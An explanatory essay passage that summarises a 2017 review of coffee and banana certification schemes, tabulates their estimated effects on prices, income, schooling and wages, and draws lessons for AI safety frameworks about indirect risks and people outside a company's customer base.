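Certification of crops such as coffee and bananas in poorer countries often aims to help farmers and workers, who can tell researchers whether their lives have improved. If animal welfare schemes had mixed results only because animals can't speak, crop schemes should do better. *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 43 impact evaluations and used 136 qualitative studies to help explain them.

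| Outcome | Estimated effect of certification | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Prices farmers received | +14% | +4% to +24% |
| Income from certified crops | +11% | +2% to +20% |
| Schooling of farmers' children | +7% | 0% to +12% |
| Farmers' total household income | No clear effect | – |
| Wages of hired workers | −13% | −22% to −3% |

These figures are standardised to compare different outcomes, so a 14 percent effect doesn't mean that farmers received exactly 14 percent more money. The evidence is also thin. It covers only 12 of the dozens of schemes, and Oya and colleagues rated most of the evaluations they combined as having a moderate or high risk of bias. The finding that wages fell depends on one research team's work, and the other wage studies together show no clear effect.

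The schemes most clearly improved the things they could change most directly, such as prices. Household income also depended on many other things, including how much of it came from the certified crop and how much of that crop the family could sell as certified. A safety framework might have the same limitation. It can directly change how many tests a company runs and how much it publishes, but the risk of a disaster also depends on what rivals, thieves and customers do.

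Workers may have gained less than farmers partly because of gaps in the rules. Schemes often applied their labour standards only to large plantations and processing plants, which left out people who worked for small farmers. In some places the standards also required no more than national law, or buyers enforced them inconsistently. So being able to complain doesn't help people much when a scheme doesn't cover them. This matters for AI because many of the people a model could harm will never have been customers of the company that made it.
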